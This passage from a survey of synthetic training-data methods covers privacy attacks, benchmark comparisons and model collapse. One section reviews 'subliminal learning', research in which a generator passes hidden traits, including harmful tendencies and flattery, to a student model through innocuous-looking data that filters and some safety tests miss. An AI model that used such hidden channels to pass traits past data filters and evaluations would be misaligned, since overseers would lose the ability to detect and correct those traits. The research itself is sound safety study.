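Matching real proportions also reproduces real inequalities. If most engineers in the source are men, most of the generated ones will be too. Because the proportions are explicit, a user who wants a different balance can change the target. The same loop could in principle control how often each subject occurs in generated reviews, which AttrPrompt leaves to independent random draws. However, Tang and colleagues didn't test it on such text, and it works only for countable properties.

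### Private records

Methods that start from real records are hardest to apply to private data. Removing names does not guarantee privacy, because generated text can reveal whose records the generator learned from even when it copies none of them.

*The Canary's Echo* (2025) tests this with canaries, which are distinctive invented records that researchers add to the private data. An attacker who sees only the generated text then tries to work out which canaries the generator learned from. The strangest canaries are easiest to detect with access to the model, but they work poorly here because the generator rarely writes anything like them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that the attack succeeds by counting how often short sequences of words occur. A canary with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending is easiest to detect from the generated text alone, because the beginning makes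 the generator likely to write something similar and the ending makes that text recognisable.

The main defence is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single record can influence the output. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a very small number. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, adding one patient's record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, so the formal guarantee is weak, although actual leakage may be far lower. The usual method is to train the generator on the private records while capping each record's effect on the parameters and adding random noise. The guarantee then covers everything the generator writes, however much that is.

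This protection makes the data less useful. In *SynthTextEval* (2025), text generated with it (ε = 8) contained fewer personal details from the real records than text generated without it, but was of lower quality and less useful for training. The size of the loss depends on the task. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025), the protection slightly reduced student models' ability to recognise causes of death but strongly reduced their ability to recognise a book's genre.

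Even these results may be too favourable. *SynBench* (2025), which compares generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters, calls private text generation an unsolved problem. The more the private texts differed from the generators' pretraining data, the more quality fell. If the supposedly private test data were already public, the generator may have learned them before the protected training began. The generated text then looks better than it would for truly private records, and the formal guarantee doesn't cover the earlier exposure. Attackers could also detect some records even at strict privacy settings.

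*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) avoids earlier exposure by using reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, which appeared after every model in the experiment had been released. A student model trained on the protected text approached the 34.60% achieved by training on the real reviews, so protecting text doesn't have to make it much less useful. Summary statistics need protection too, since a cell in a detailed table can describe only one person. But adding noise to a few hundred counts is much simpler than training a language model privately.

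## Comparisons on the same tasks

Most scores from the papers that introduced these methods cannot be compared directly, because each paper used its own generator, dataset size and student model. Divekar and Durrett came closer to a direct comparison by training one kind of student on datasets that earlier researchers had released, as did Yu and colleagues by adding AttrPrompt's attributes to four earlier methods. A few later papers reran several methods with the same generator.

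### Released datasets, one student

Divekar and Durrett cut each released dataset to 6,000 examples and trained five DistilBERT students on it with the same settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. Self-BLEU and MAUVE are out of 100, and lower Self-BLEU means more diversity. Llama-2 13B generated the SynthesizRR texts from prompts that included a retrieved document but no examples.

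| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Entity entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | ReGen | 82.7 | 56.5 | 8.1 | 68.1 |
| AG News | AttrPrompt | 79.8 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 52.8 |
| AG News | SynthesizRR | 85.3 | 29.3 | 7.1 | 89.5 |
| AG News | Gold | 90.8 | 17.1 | 6.6 | – |
| IMDb | SunGen | 84.9 | 15.4 | 4.9 | 68.7 |
| IMDb | S3 | 87.1 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 62.0 |
| IMDb | SynthesizRR | 82.9 | 66.3 | 5.7 | 58.5 |
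| IMDb | Gold | 91.3 | 27.9 | 7.5 | – |
| SST-2 | ZeroGen | 82.4 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 52.0 |
| SST-2 | AttrPrompt | 80.8 | 71.5 | 3.4 | 50.0 |
| SST-2 | SynthesizRR | 80.2 | 41.9 | 4.5 | 50.0 |
| SST-2 | Gold | 88.2 | 35.5 | 3.2 | – |
| Yelp | AttrPrompt | 89.3 | 70.3 | 3.4 | 55.9 |
| Yelp | SynthesizRR | 85.6 | 70.2 | 5.4 | 67.9 |
| Yelp | Gold | 94.5 | 27.5 | 7.1 | – |

With three example pairs in the prompt, SynthesizRR reached 84.6% on AG News, 84.8% on IMDb, 83.8% on SST-2 and 89.9% on Yelp. These scores would put it first on every task except IMDb, where S3 scored higher but had the advantage of using 25,000 labelled reviews to find its student model's errors.

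The table can't be used to rank the earlier methods, because no two of them appear together on more than one task. ProGen is missing because its data was not released, and SunGen appears only on IMDb for the same reason.

Many of the gaps between methods are also smaller than the differences between versions of one method. Divekar and Durrett tried eight versions of SynthesizRR, varying the generator, the search method and whether the prompt had example pairs. Their accuracy on IMDb ranged from 74.1% to 86.3%, while SunGen and S3 were 2.2 points apart. AttrPrompt's datasets already had 6,000 examples, so the rerun should have reproduced the original scores, but its scores were 1.3 to 2.9 points lower. A lead of two or three points in this table is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

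Cutting every dataset to the same size hurts methods that rely on volume. SunGen's accuracy on IMDb was 4.5 points lower in the rerun than the 89.4% reported with 200,000 examples, and ZeroGen's on SST-2 was 4.9 points lower than the reported 87.3%. S3 lost only 1.9 points when cut from 21,200 examples to 6,000. GPT2-XL is free to download and cheap to run, so few people using it would stop at 6,000 texts.

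Diversity and resemblance scores don't consistently predict which dataset trains the better student. On AG News, the datasets rank in the same order on accuracy as on MAUVE, the resemblance score. On Yelp, the student trained on the dataset with the higher MAUVE did worse. On IMDb, S3's reviews repeat one another's phrases far more than SunGen's do, but the student trained on S3's reviews did better.

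### Adding attributes to four other methods

Yu and colleagues ran SuperGen, SunGen, ProGen and ReGen on two of their own tasks, the New York Times topics and the Amazon product categories, first with class names alone and then with AttrPrompt's attributes. SuperGen and SunGen are designed to limit the harm from wrong labels, and ProGen gives the generator its most helpful examples. ReGen retrieves real texts, and the attributes served as extra search terms for it. The first row shows the plain prompt and AttrPrompt alone.

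| Method | News, plain | News, with attributes | Amazon, plain | Amazon, with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further method | 75.47 | 81.30 | 57.34 | 66.08 |
| SuperGen | 76.11 | 82.05 | 58.17 | 66.76 |
| SunGen | 75.82 | 81.65 | 54.30 | 63.89 |
| ProGen | 77.05 | 80.93 | 58.40 | 66.43 |
| ReGen | 70.01 | 82.18 | 34.70 | 58.40 |

Adding attributes to ProGen raised its accuracy on the news articles from 77.05% to 80.93%, still below the 81.30% from attributes alone. On Amazon, ProGen's feedback added 0.35 points to the accuracy from attributes alone. SuperGen added about 0.7 points on both tasks, and SunGen lowered the Amazon result by 2 points. By contrast, adding attributes to a method raised its accuracy by 4 to 24 points.

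Yu and colleagues conclude that a lack of variety limits these datasets more than wrong labels do. The news results support this well, but the Amazon results are less clear. About half of the gain from attributes on Amazon came from removing ambiguous subtopics, compared with less than a sixth on news, so unclear labels seem to have mattered about as much as missing variety on Amazon.

SunGen could not have repaired those labels, because its robust loss requires most labels to be correct, and most labels within an ambiguous subtopic can be wrong. AttrPrompt prevents such errors by changing the prompt.

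### Why film reviews suggested the opposite

Earlier results on sentiment had made wrong labels look like the main problem. Yu and colleagues also compared published scores on IMDb, SST-2, Yelp and AG News, and SunGen had the highest average, 87.12%, compared with 85.73% for AttrPrompt and 81.93% for the plain GPT-3.5 prompt. SunGen led AttrPrompt by about 3.5 points on IMDb and 6 on SST-2. (The table appears to swap the IMDb and SST-2 scores that it copies from earlier papers. This hardly affects SunGen, but it makes ProGen look 3 points better on IMDb than it was.)

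SunGen's lead comes partly from using 200,000 examples, compared with AttrPrompt's 6,000. When Divekar and Durrett reran SunGen with 6,000 examples, its accuracy on IMDb was one point lower than the accuracy Yu and colleagues reported for AttrPrompt.

The generators also had opposite faults. GPT2-XL wrote varied reviews, but about a quarter of its IMDb labels were wrong, so SunGen had a lot to correct. GPT-3.5 follows the requested label more reliably but repeats itself. Even with attributes, its reviews had a Self-BLEU of 70 or more, compared with about 15 for the GPT2-XL datasets. Correcting labels was useful in 2022, but with later models it became more useful to increase variety.

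Attributes also have less potential to help on sentiment tasks. Most favourable reviews share general words of praise whatever they are about, so the student model doesn't need training examples on every subject. A list of subtopics is much more useful when the student has to tell 26 subjects apart.

Work in other languages found a similar difference between tasks. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, had Llama-3 70B write examples in 11 languages, with ten real examples in each prompt. Small classifiers trained on the generated examples did not beat Llama-3 itself on two-class sentiment. When the task was to sort user requests into ten kinds, the classifiers beat Llama-3 with ten generated examples and eventually led by up to 40 points in the less common languages. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) also found that sentiment was the only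 kind of task where classifiers trained on generated data did worse than the open models that classified directly.

Binary sentiment tasks are now barely useful for comparing methods. In *ContinuousBench* (2026), Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 94.2% on IMDb without training, 96.4% after training on generated reviews and 97.0% after training on real ones. Generated reviews that worked as well as real ones could therefore have raised the untrained score by only 2.8 points.

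### What else differs between the methods

When two methods are compared, several other things usually differ too. The table shows what went into each method's data for the sentiment and news tasks in Divekar and Durrett's rerun. The last column gives the largest dataset with results in each method's original paper.

| Method | Generator | Input besides the label names | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
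| ZeroGen | GPT2-XL | None | 200,000 |
| SunGen | GPT2-XL | None | 200,000, chosen from a million |
| ProGen | GPT2-XL | None | 100,000 |
| ReGen | None (retrieves texts) | Unlabelled corpus | 20,000 |
| S3 | GPT-3.5 | 25,000 labelled reviews | 21,200 |
| AttrPrompt | GPT-3.5 | Attributes that a person selected | 6,000 |
| SynthesizRR | Llama-2 13B or Claude Instant | 200 labelled examples and a corpus | 6,000 |

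Divekar and Durrett fixed the student and the dataset size, but that leaves the first two differences in place. S3's lead over SunGen on IMDb could come from feedback on real errors, from the 25,000 labelled reviews or from GPT-3.5. Yu and colleagues' experiment is better on this point because they tested each method with and without the same attributes.

The choice of student model can reverse the ranking of training datasets. On the news task, BERT-base scored 8 points lower with plain-prompt data than with gold data. But when Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on fixed SentenceBERT embeddings, plain-prompt data gave a score 3 points higher than gold data (84.32% against 81.16%), and AttrPrompt's data gave one almost 8 points higher than gold data.

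Almost every comparison also comes from researchers introducing their own method, which usually wins. They know how to get the best out of it and have less reason to tune the others. Huang and colleagues compare DataGen with 13 earlier systems in a table of ticks and crosses, where only DataGen has no crosses, but the table lists features, not measured results. The most trustworthy results in such papers are often the rankings of older methods against one another, because the researchers have no stake in them.

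### One generator for every method

In *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran ZeroGen, ProGen and AttrPrompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator. They generated 5,000 texts with each method and trained a DistilBERT student on each set. Their own method, MoP, groups 1,000 real texts, has a model describe the typical author of each group, and puts one description and one real text in every prompt. A small network learns which description and text to choose. The table gives F1 scores.

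| Training data | AG News | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGen | 62.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 | 82.1 |
| ProGen | 72.2 | 84.3 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| AttrPrompt | 83.6 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| MoP | 87.1 | 86.7 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| Gold | 90.3 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 87.7 |

With the generator held constant, attributes still helped most on AG News, the only one of the four tasks with more than two classes. AttrPrompt beat ZeroGen there by 21 points and ProGen by 11, but came last on IMDb. ProGen's feedback improved on ZeroGen's results for AG News and SST-2 but made results slightly worse on the other two tasks. ProGen's news texts were closer to real ones than AttrPrompt's (a MAUVE score of 77 against 65), but the student trained on them was much weaker.

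MoP came first on all four tasks, but it was the only method given 1,000 real texts to imitate. Without real texts in the prompts, its MAUVE score on AG News fell from 87 to 55, below all three older methods. Its advantage probably also shows how much real examples help.

In *Attributes as Textual Genes*, Han, Liu and Huang (2025) varied the generator instead. They gave every method two real examples and trained RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, on the generated data. The relation columns show averages over four tasks in which the student identifies how two things named in a sentence, such as a drug and a protein, are related. Scores are F1.

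| Generator | AG News, plain | AG News, attributes | StackExchange, plain | StackExchange, attributes | Relations, plain | Relations, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 40.2 | 47.9 | 68.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 81.3 | 52.2 | 49.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| Phi-4 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 59.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 82.9 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 55.4 | 65.8 |

Adding attributes to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's scores by about 8 points on AG News and StackExchange, much as Yu and colleagues had found. With the other three generators, the gain on AG News disappeared, and on StackExchange attributes lowered the scores for GPT-4o and Llama by about 3 points. GPT-3.5 seems to have been unusually poor with plain prompts. Yu and colleagues also found that, with a plain prompt, it produced worse training data on average than text-curie-001, an older and weaker OpenAI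 model.

Attributes still helped on the relation tasks, adding 10 points for Llama, 5 for Phi-4 and 2 for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues also used their own attribute lists and do not mention removing ambiguous values, which had mattered so much on Amazon. Still, the differences between models make one generator's result a poor guide to another's, and all four of these models are now old.

Filtering had less effect. Curated LLM, which discards generated examples based on how a model learns them, changed the average score on the relation tasks by less than 2 points with every generator. On AG News, it raised GPT-3.5's score by 6.5 points but the other generators' scores by less than 1 point.

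Han and colleagues' own method, Genetic Prompt, picks two dissimilar texts and asks the model to write a new one that takes some attributes from each and changes the rest. With GPT-4o, it averaged 79.1 on the relation tasks, 9 points more than the attribute-based method. On StackExchange, it scored 49.8, less than the plain prompt did.

### Adding generated data to gold data

The choice of method matters less when gold data are also available. Han and colleagues combined each gold training set with an equal amount of data generated by Llama. Across the six classification tasks, the plain prompt's data raised the student's score by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 0.8 for filtering, 0.8 for attributes and 1.9 for Genetic Prompt. On two summarisation tasks, the plain prompt's data lowered the score by 2.5 and 4.3 points, while data generated with attributes lowered it by 0.7 and 0.5.

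Yu and colleagues found a somewhat larger difference on their four tasks. Adding AttrPrompt's texts to gold data beat adding plain texts by 1.0 to 2.3 points. On Amazon, adding plain texts lowered accuracy slightly, while adding AttrPrompt's raised it by 1.7 points. Even so, a user with a full gold dataset has little to gain from a more elaborate generation method, except perhaps for rare classes.

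### Comparisons at equal cost

Most comparisons fix the number of examples, but users usually have a fixed budget. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and generated data at equal cost for training chat models. Each example was a request with a better and a worse answer. They estimated that human examples cost $1.30 each, while generated ones cost about 1 cent for general requests and 2 cents for summaries. At these prices, $400 buys 307 human examples or about 39,000 generated ones for general requests.

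One study compared generated and human data by training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measuring how often a language model preferred their answers to human-approved ones. At every budget up to $1,000, generated data did at least as well as human data. Most of the improvement from generated data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which adding more hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Models trained on human data improved more slowly but kept improving. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models overtook the best result from generated data on general requests, but none did on summaries.

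The measure may favour generated data, because language models both labelled the generated pairs and judged the final results. In 100 comparisons checked by two human annotators, the final judge agreed with each annotator about as often as they agreed with each other, but for summaries this was only 60% of the time. The price of the human data is an estimate based on one earlier project, although a much lower price would still leave a large gap.

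When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data and the rest to generated data, the mixture almost always did worse than the better source alone. For summaries, Llama's win rate was between 52% and 56% with mixtures, 59% with human data and 72% with generated data. This seems to contradict Ashok and May, who found that adding 125 human examples reliably improved a generated dataset, but the tasks were very different. Ashok and May tested whether a student's answers matched human ones, so the student could learn exactly what the test required from human examples. Banerjee and colleagues measured a judge's general preference.

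None of these experiments compares all four families on the same budget, but AttrPrompt's prices allow a partial comparison. Its longer prompts raised the price per thousand texts by 13% to 38%, for example from $0.76 to $1.05 for news articles. This increase is small compared with the 95% of the budget that AttrPrompt could save. The larger expense is the time a person spends choosing the attributes, which Yu and colleagues do not price.

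The large model can also do the task itself instead of generating training data. GPT-3.5 cost $5.44 per thousand news articles when it classified them directly. Generating the 9,000 AttrPrompt articles cost about $9.45, so generation is cheaper beyond roughly 1,700 classifications, excluding the cost of training and running the student. The student was also 7 points more accurate than GPT-3.5.

Asking for several examples in one prompt may be the improvement that needs the least computation. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that this raised the student model's F1 by 6 to 43.8 points. It also tested a feedback loop in which models repeatedly generate samples, criticise the prompt and revise it. The loop made the texts more varied but needed many extra model calls, and whether it helped the student model depended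 on the task.

### Matching the method to the fault

A family of methods helps most when the information it adds corrects a particular dataset's flaw. The table lists filtering separately from steering, and documents separately from existing datasets, because they have different limitations.

| Family | What it needs | Fault it repairs | What it cannot repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generation | A task description and label names | A lack of any training data | Repetition, wrong labels and subjects the generator never writes about | Running the generator |
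| Feedback: filtering and weighting | A surplus of examples, and a student, judge or program to check them | Scattered wrong labels and useless examples | Missing kinds of text, and errors that the checker shares | Discarded examples and extra training or checking |
| Feedback: steering | Repeated training of a student, and a validation set | Poor prompts, and gaps that the validation set reveals | Gaps that the validation set shares | Computing, plus real examples if the validation set is to reveal gaps |
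| Attribute control | Lists of properties and values | Repetition, and vague boundaries between classes | Anything missing from the lists or unknown to the generator | A person's time, and slightly longer prompts |
| Reference data: documents | A relevant corpus, and usually some labelled examples | Generic content and a narrow range of names | Documents that don't fit the label, and experiences that the corpus doesn't describe | Finding and searching the corpus |
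| Reference data: existing datasets | A dataset for a similar task | The wrong format, and near-duplicate examples | Errors, private details and leaked test questions in the source | Finding a suitable dataset and rewriting every row |

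## Faults that inspecting the examples does not reveal

A dataset can have correct labels, varied texts and a realistic style and still harm the models trained on it. A student model can acquire one of the generator's preferences from texts that never mention it. When models train on generated data over several rounds, whole kinds of text can disappear even if no individual example is faulty.

### Subliminal learning

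Cloud, Le and colleagues described the first fault in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. Give a copy of a language model a trait, for example with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every request) telling it to love owls.
2. Have this copy, the generator, continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
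4. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from the unmodified model. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

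*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment and added preference for a politician as a trait. A control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a generator that favoured Trump named him in about 78%.

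Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers written by a generator with a preference for pandas from the control numbers. It did little better than guessing, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5. The effect became stronger when the generator was restricted to one-digit numbers, which should leave less room for a hidden signal.

The effect is also inconsistent. It was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral. It was also weaker with chess moves than with numbers. Some Qwen students named the generator's favourite animal less often than the control did.

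*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured what fraction of a generator's shift in harmful tendencies reached a student trained only on harmless answers. The fraction was as high as 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and between 0.25 and 0.32 for Llama-2 once the shift was large enough. However, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes, nobody filtered those answers for signs of the trait, so some of it may have been visible.

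### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that imitates its generator cannot move away from it, whatever the training texts are about. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Generator and student start from the same parameters, and the generator gets its trait through a small change d. Its outputs on the training inputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

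s = η JᵀJd

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the generator's change is

s · d = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

Suppose there are two parameters and one output, with d = (1, 2) and J = (3, −1). Then Jd = 1 and s = η(3, −1). The second parameter moves the wrong way, but s · d = η(3 − 2) = η, so the student still moves towards the generator overall.

The guarantee fails if the student starts from different parameters, because it then has a different J and its outputs differ from the generator's for many reasons besides the trait. The guarantee also covers only one small step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses, while real training takes many.

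Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument holds over a full training run. They used a small network with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. They trained the generator to classify handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same initial parameters to match only the generator's three spare outputs on random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

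The overlap between the student's training steps and the direction that improves digit reading was tiny, but it was positive on 78% of steps. Removing it cut accuracy to 10.1%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. This remedy requires knowing the trait, because the overlap can't be computed otherwise.

In language models, the signal seems to be a shift in the model's internal activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a system prompt about loving cats shifts the activations roughly in one direction. A student trained on numbers generated under this prompt learns a similar shift, which also changes its favourite animal. Removing this direction from the generator's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the effect. Different models represent the same trait by different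 directions, which would explain why transfer between them mostly fails.

### How fragile the effect is

Most of the experiments on open models use low-rank training (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is strongest when these matrices are of intermediate size and vanishes when all the weights are trained. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. But the digit network had no such matrices, so the effect doesn't always require low-rank training. Low-rank training is also a common way to train a student with less compute, so the effect is still a concern even if it is an artefact of that method.

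The system prompt used in testing also affects whether an inherited trait shows up. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it was trained on numbers from a generator that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one. A safety test that uses a different system prompt could therefore miss a trait that users will see.

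Vo and colleagues found the same gap over ten rounds, each of which trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the previous student's filtered numbers. The first generator mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers after one round and 21.1% after ten. Without the system prompt, the last students never mentioned owls, although the shift was still measurable in their activations. Two of the three starting generators were chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so these rates may be higher than usual.

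### Filters and the choice of generator

A content filter can't remove a signal that is not in the content. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the signal is carried by meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. They added random noise to the weights that generator and student share, which should mask such associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They also cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the texts destroys the signal, so having an unrelated model reword a dataset might help, though this has yet to be tested on ordinary training data.

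The simplest precaution is to choose a generator from a different family than the student's starting model. Several methods use the same family for both. Magpie used Llama-3-Instruct to write data for the base version of the same model, and in SPA and SPICE one model is both generator and student. None of these experiments tested for inherited traits, so it is unknown whether the students acquired any.

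Using a generator and a student from different model families does not fully prevent traits from transferring. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite evidence of transfer between models when the requests cover a wide range of subjects. They also studied a method that selects examples from existing preference data instead of generating new ones. It picks the examples that agree best with a hidden instruction, such as one to flatter the user. Students trained on these examples acquired the trait, even when they came from a different model than the one used to select the data.

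A model can help find faults that a reader can't see. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable, which in theory is the prompt that produced it. With number sequences from generators that had a preference for one of four animals, 18 of 20 searches returned a prompt naming the right animal. The method even worked on data from which the student had not picked up the trait, so the absence of a trait in the student doesn't prove that the data are free of it. Testing the student for one suspected trait isn't enough either, because students can also acquire related traits, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

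### How a rare category disappears

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality or variety when models train on the output of earlier models. Researchers don't agree on a definition. Some use the term when a student model is worse than the model that generated its training data, and others use it when adding more data no longer helps.

Suppose 2 of 100 film reviews are about westerns. A generator learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new reviews, each with a 2% chance of being about a western. The chance that none of them is about a western is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If each later generator learns only from the previous one's 100 reviews, westerns can't return once they disappear, and the chance that they have disappeared is a little over 50% after five rounds and about 70% after ten.

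Every review in this example can be well written and correctly labelled. Even the average share of westerns over many runs stays at 2%, because westerns become more common by luck in some of them. Real generators probably do worse, since they also tend to overproduce what is already common.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* that training each model on the previous model's output gradually distorted what the models had learned, erasing the least likely kinds of output first.

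### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the example, each round's reviews replace the previous ones. If the 100 real reviews stay in the training set instead, the two reviews of westerns stay too, though after ten rounds they might be only 2 of 1,100.

Estimating an average shows the difference more exactly. Suppose a model estimates the average film rating from n real ratings with variance σ², so that its expected squared error is σ²/n. It then generates n ratings around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. If the new ratings replace the old, each round adds another σ²/n, and after ten rounds the error is 11 times the original. If they join the old ones, the first generated batch is half of the data, the second a third, and so on. The error is then

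(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however many rounds follow.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showing that test error can stay bounded when generated data accumulate alongside the real data. However, a bounded error can still be larger than the original error. In the example, ten generated batches raised the error by 56%, while ten more batches of real ratings would have cut it to an eleventh of the original.

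### Why a small share can still hurt

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens when the training set grows but a fixed share of it, p, is generated. For linear regression with a very large dataset, they found that generated data add about

p² · tr Δ

to the test error, where tr Δ measures how far the rule behind the generated data departs from the real one. More data of the same mixture can't reduce this term.

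Suppose the real relation is y = 2x plus noise, and the generator has learned y = 2.1x. A student trained on a mixture in which a fraction p of the examples is synthetic learns a slope of about 2 + 0.1p, which leaves a squared error of 0.01p². If the noise and inputs have variance 1, the squared error from sampling is about 1/N for N examples.

| Generated share | Error that remains | Examples at which sampling error is equally small |
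|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Dohmatob and colleagues say that as little as 1% of generated data can cause collapse. This is right in the sense that 1% can stop further improvement, but the remaining error is proportional to the square of the generated share, so 1% does serious harm only when there is a great deal of real data. Giving generated examples less weight reduces this error but doesn't remove it unless the weight is close to zero. In their analysis, poor generated data generally harm larger models more, although they may harm extremely large models less.

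In the same example, adding generated data helps only when real examples are scarce. With 20 real examples, the error is about 0.05, and adding 20 generated ones lowers it to 0.0275. With 1,000 real examples, the error is 0.001, and adding 1,000 generated ones triples the error. In practice, SuperGen's data also went from helping to hurting as the number of gold examples grew.

This result is compatible with the one on accumulation. Error can stay within bounds and still stop improving.

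### What an outside check can prevent

A verifier that accepts or rejects examples adds information that the generator lacks. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic. A student model trained on 10 million unverified generated examples, 50 times the size of the generator's training set, did worse than the generator. Selecting the examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

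Verifiers are rarely perfect, and a model trained over many rounds on the examples they accept takes on their errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied linear regression in which only the first model is trained on real data. The verifier has an estimate of the correct parameters and accepts examples that fit this estimate closely enough. The researchers prove that repeated training converges to the verifier's estimate rather than to the true parameters.

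Suppose the true value is 2.0, the model's initial estimate is 1.5, and the verifier treats 2.2 as correct. The verifier accepts more of the model's higher answers than its lower ones, so each new model, trained on the accepted answers, gives a higher estimate than the last. The estimates improve until they reach 2.0, then get worse until they settle at 2.2. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimates reach 2.2, but they still settle there. Early gains are therefore weak evidence about later rounds.

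Those early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images when a verifier was used, but degraded badly and lost their variety without one.

Even a verifier that knows every right answer may not be enough. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) let an exact verifier accept any answer within a distance δ of the truth and found that the result depends on how much the generator varies its answers.

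For example, a model's answers to a question might average 10.3 when the correct answer is 10, with answers accepted for training only if they are within δ = 0.1 of the correct one. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 1, about 8% are accepted, and these average about 10.001, so training on them almost removes the error. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, about one answer in 30,000 is accepted. Nearly all the accepted examples then come from questions the model already answered correctly, and it learns almost nothing.

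In the favourable case, with d parameters, n real examples, m generated ones and answers that vary by σ, the squared error falls from roughly d/n to roughly

(d/n)(δ/σ)⁴ + dδσ/m

The first term is what remains of the original error, and it shrinks by a constant factor each round. The second is new sampling error, which grows if the answers vary too much, because fewer of them pass the check. If training updates only some of the parameters, errors in the frozen ones remain, and a stricter check can make the result worse.

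Verifying answers also does not control which questions the model practises. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* describes a model that trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. It got better at some skills it already had, such as solving problems about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra, a difference that an average score could hide.

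That paper's remedy, KITE, estimates which skills are weak, generates questions about them, and keeps those on which the model's own answers moderately disagree. A stronger external model supplies the checked answers. On four reasoning tests, KITE raised Qwen-3-4B's average from 71.10 to 72.86, compared with 71.92 for human data and 71.45 for Self-Instruct. Self-Instruct also raised the average, so with checked answers the usual result here was a small gain, and KITE's was slightly larger.

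### Which methods are most exposed

No experiment compares the families of methods on either fault, so any ranking is an inference from how they work.

Whether a student inherits the generator's traits probably depends more on the student's task than on its model family. In the language-model experiments, the student learns to reproduce the generator's text word for word. A DistilBERT classifier trained on GPT-2's reviews learns only to predict labels, and it starts from different parameters. It can still pick up visible biases, such as a link between tennis and Australia, but it is unlikely to pick up a hidden preference. Students that learn to write answers are much more likely to do so, especially when they share a base model with the generator.

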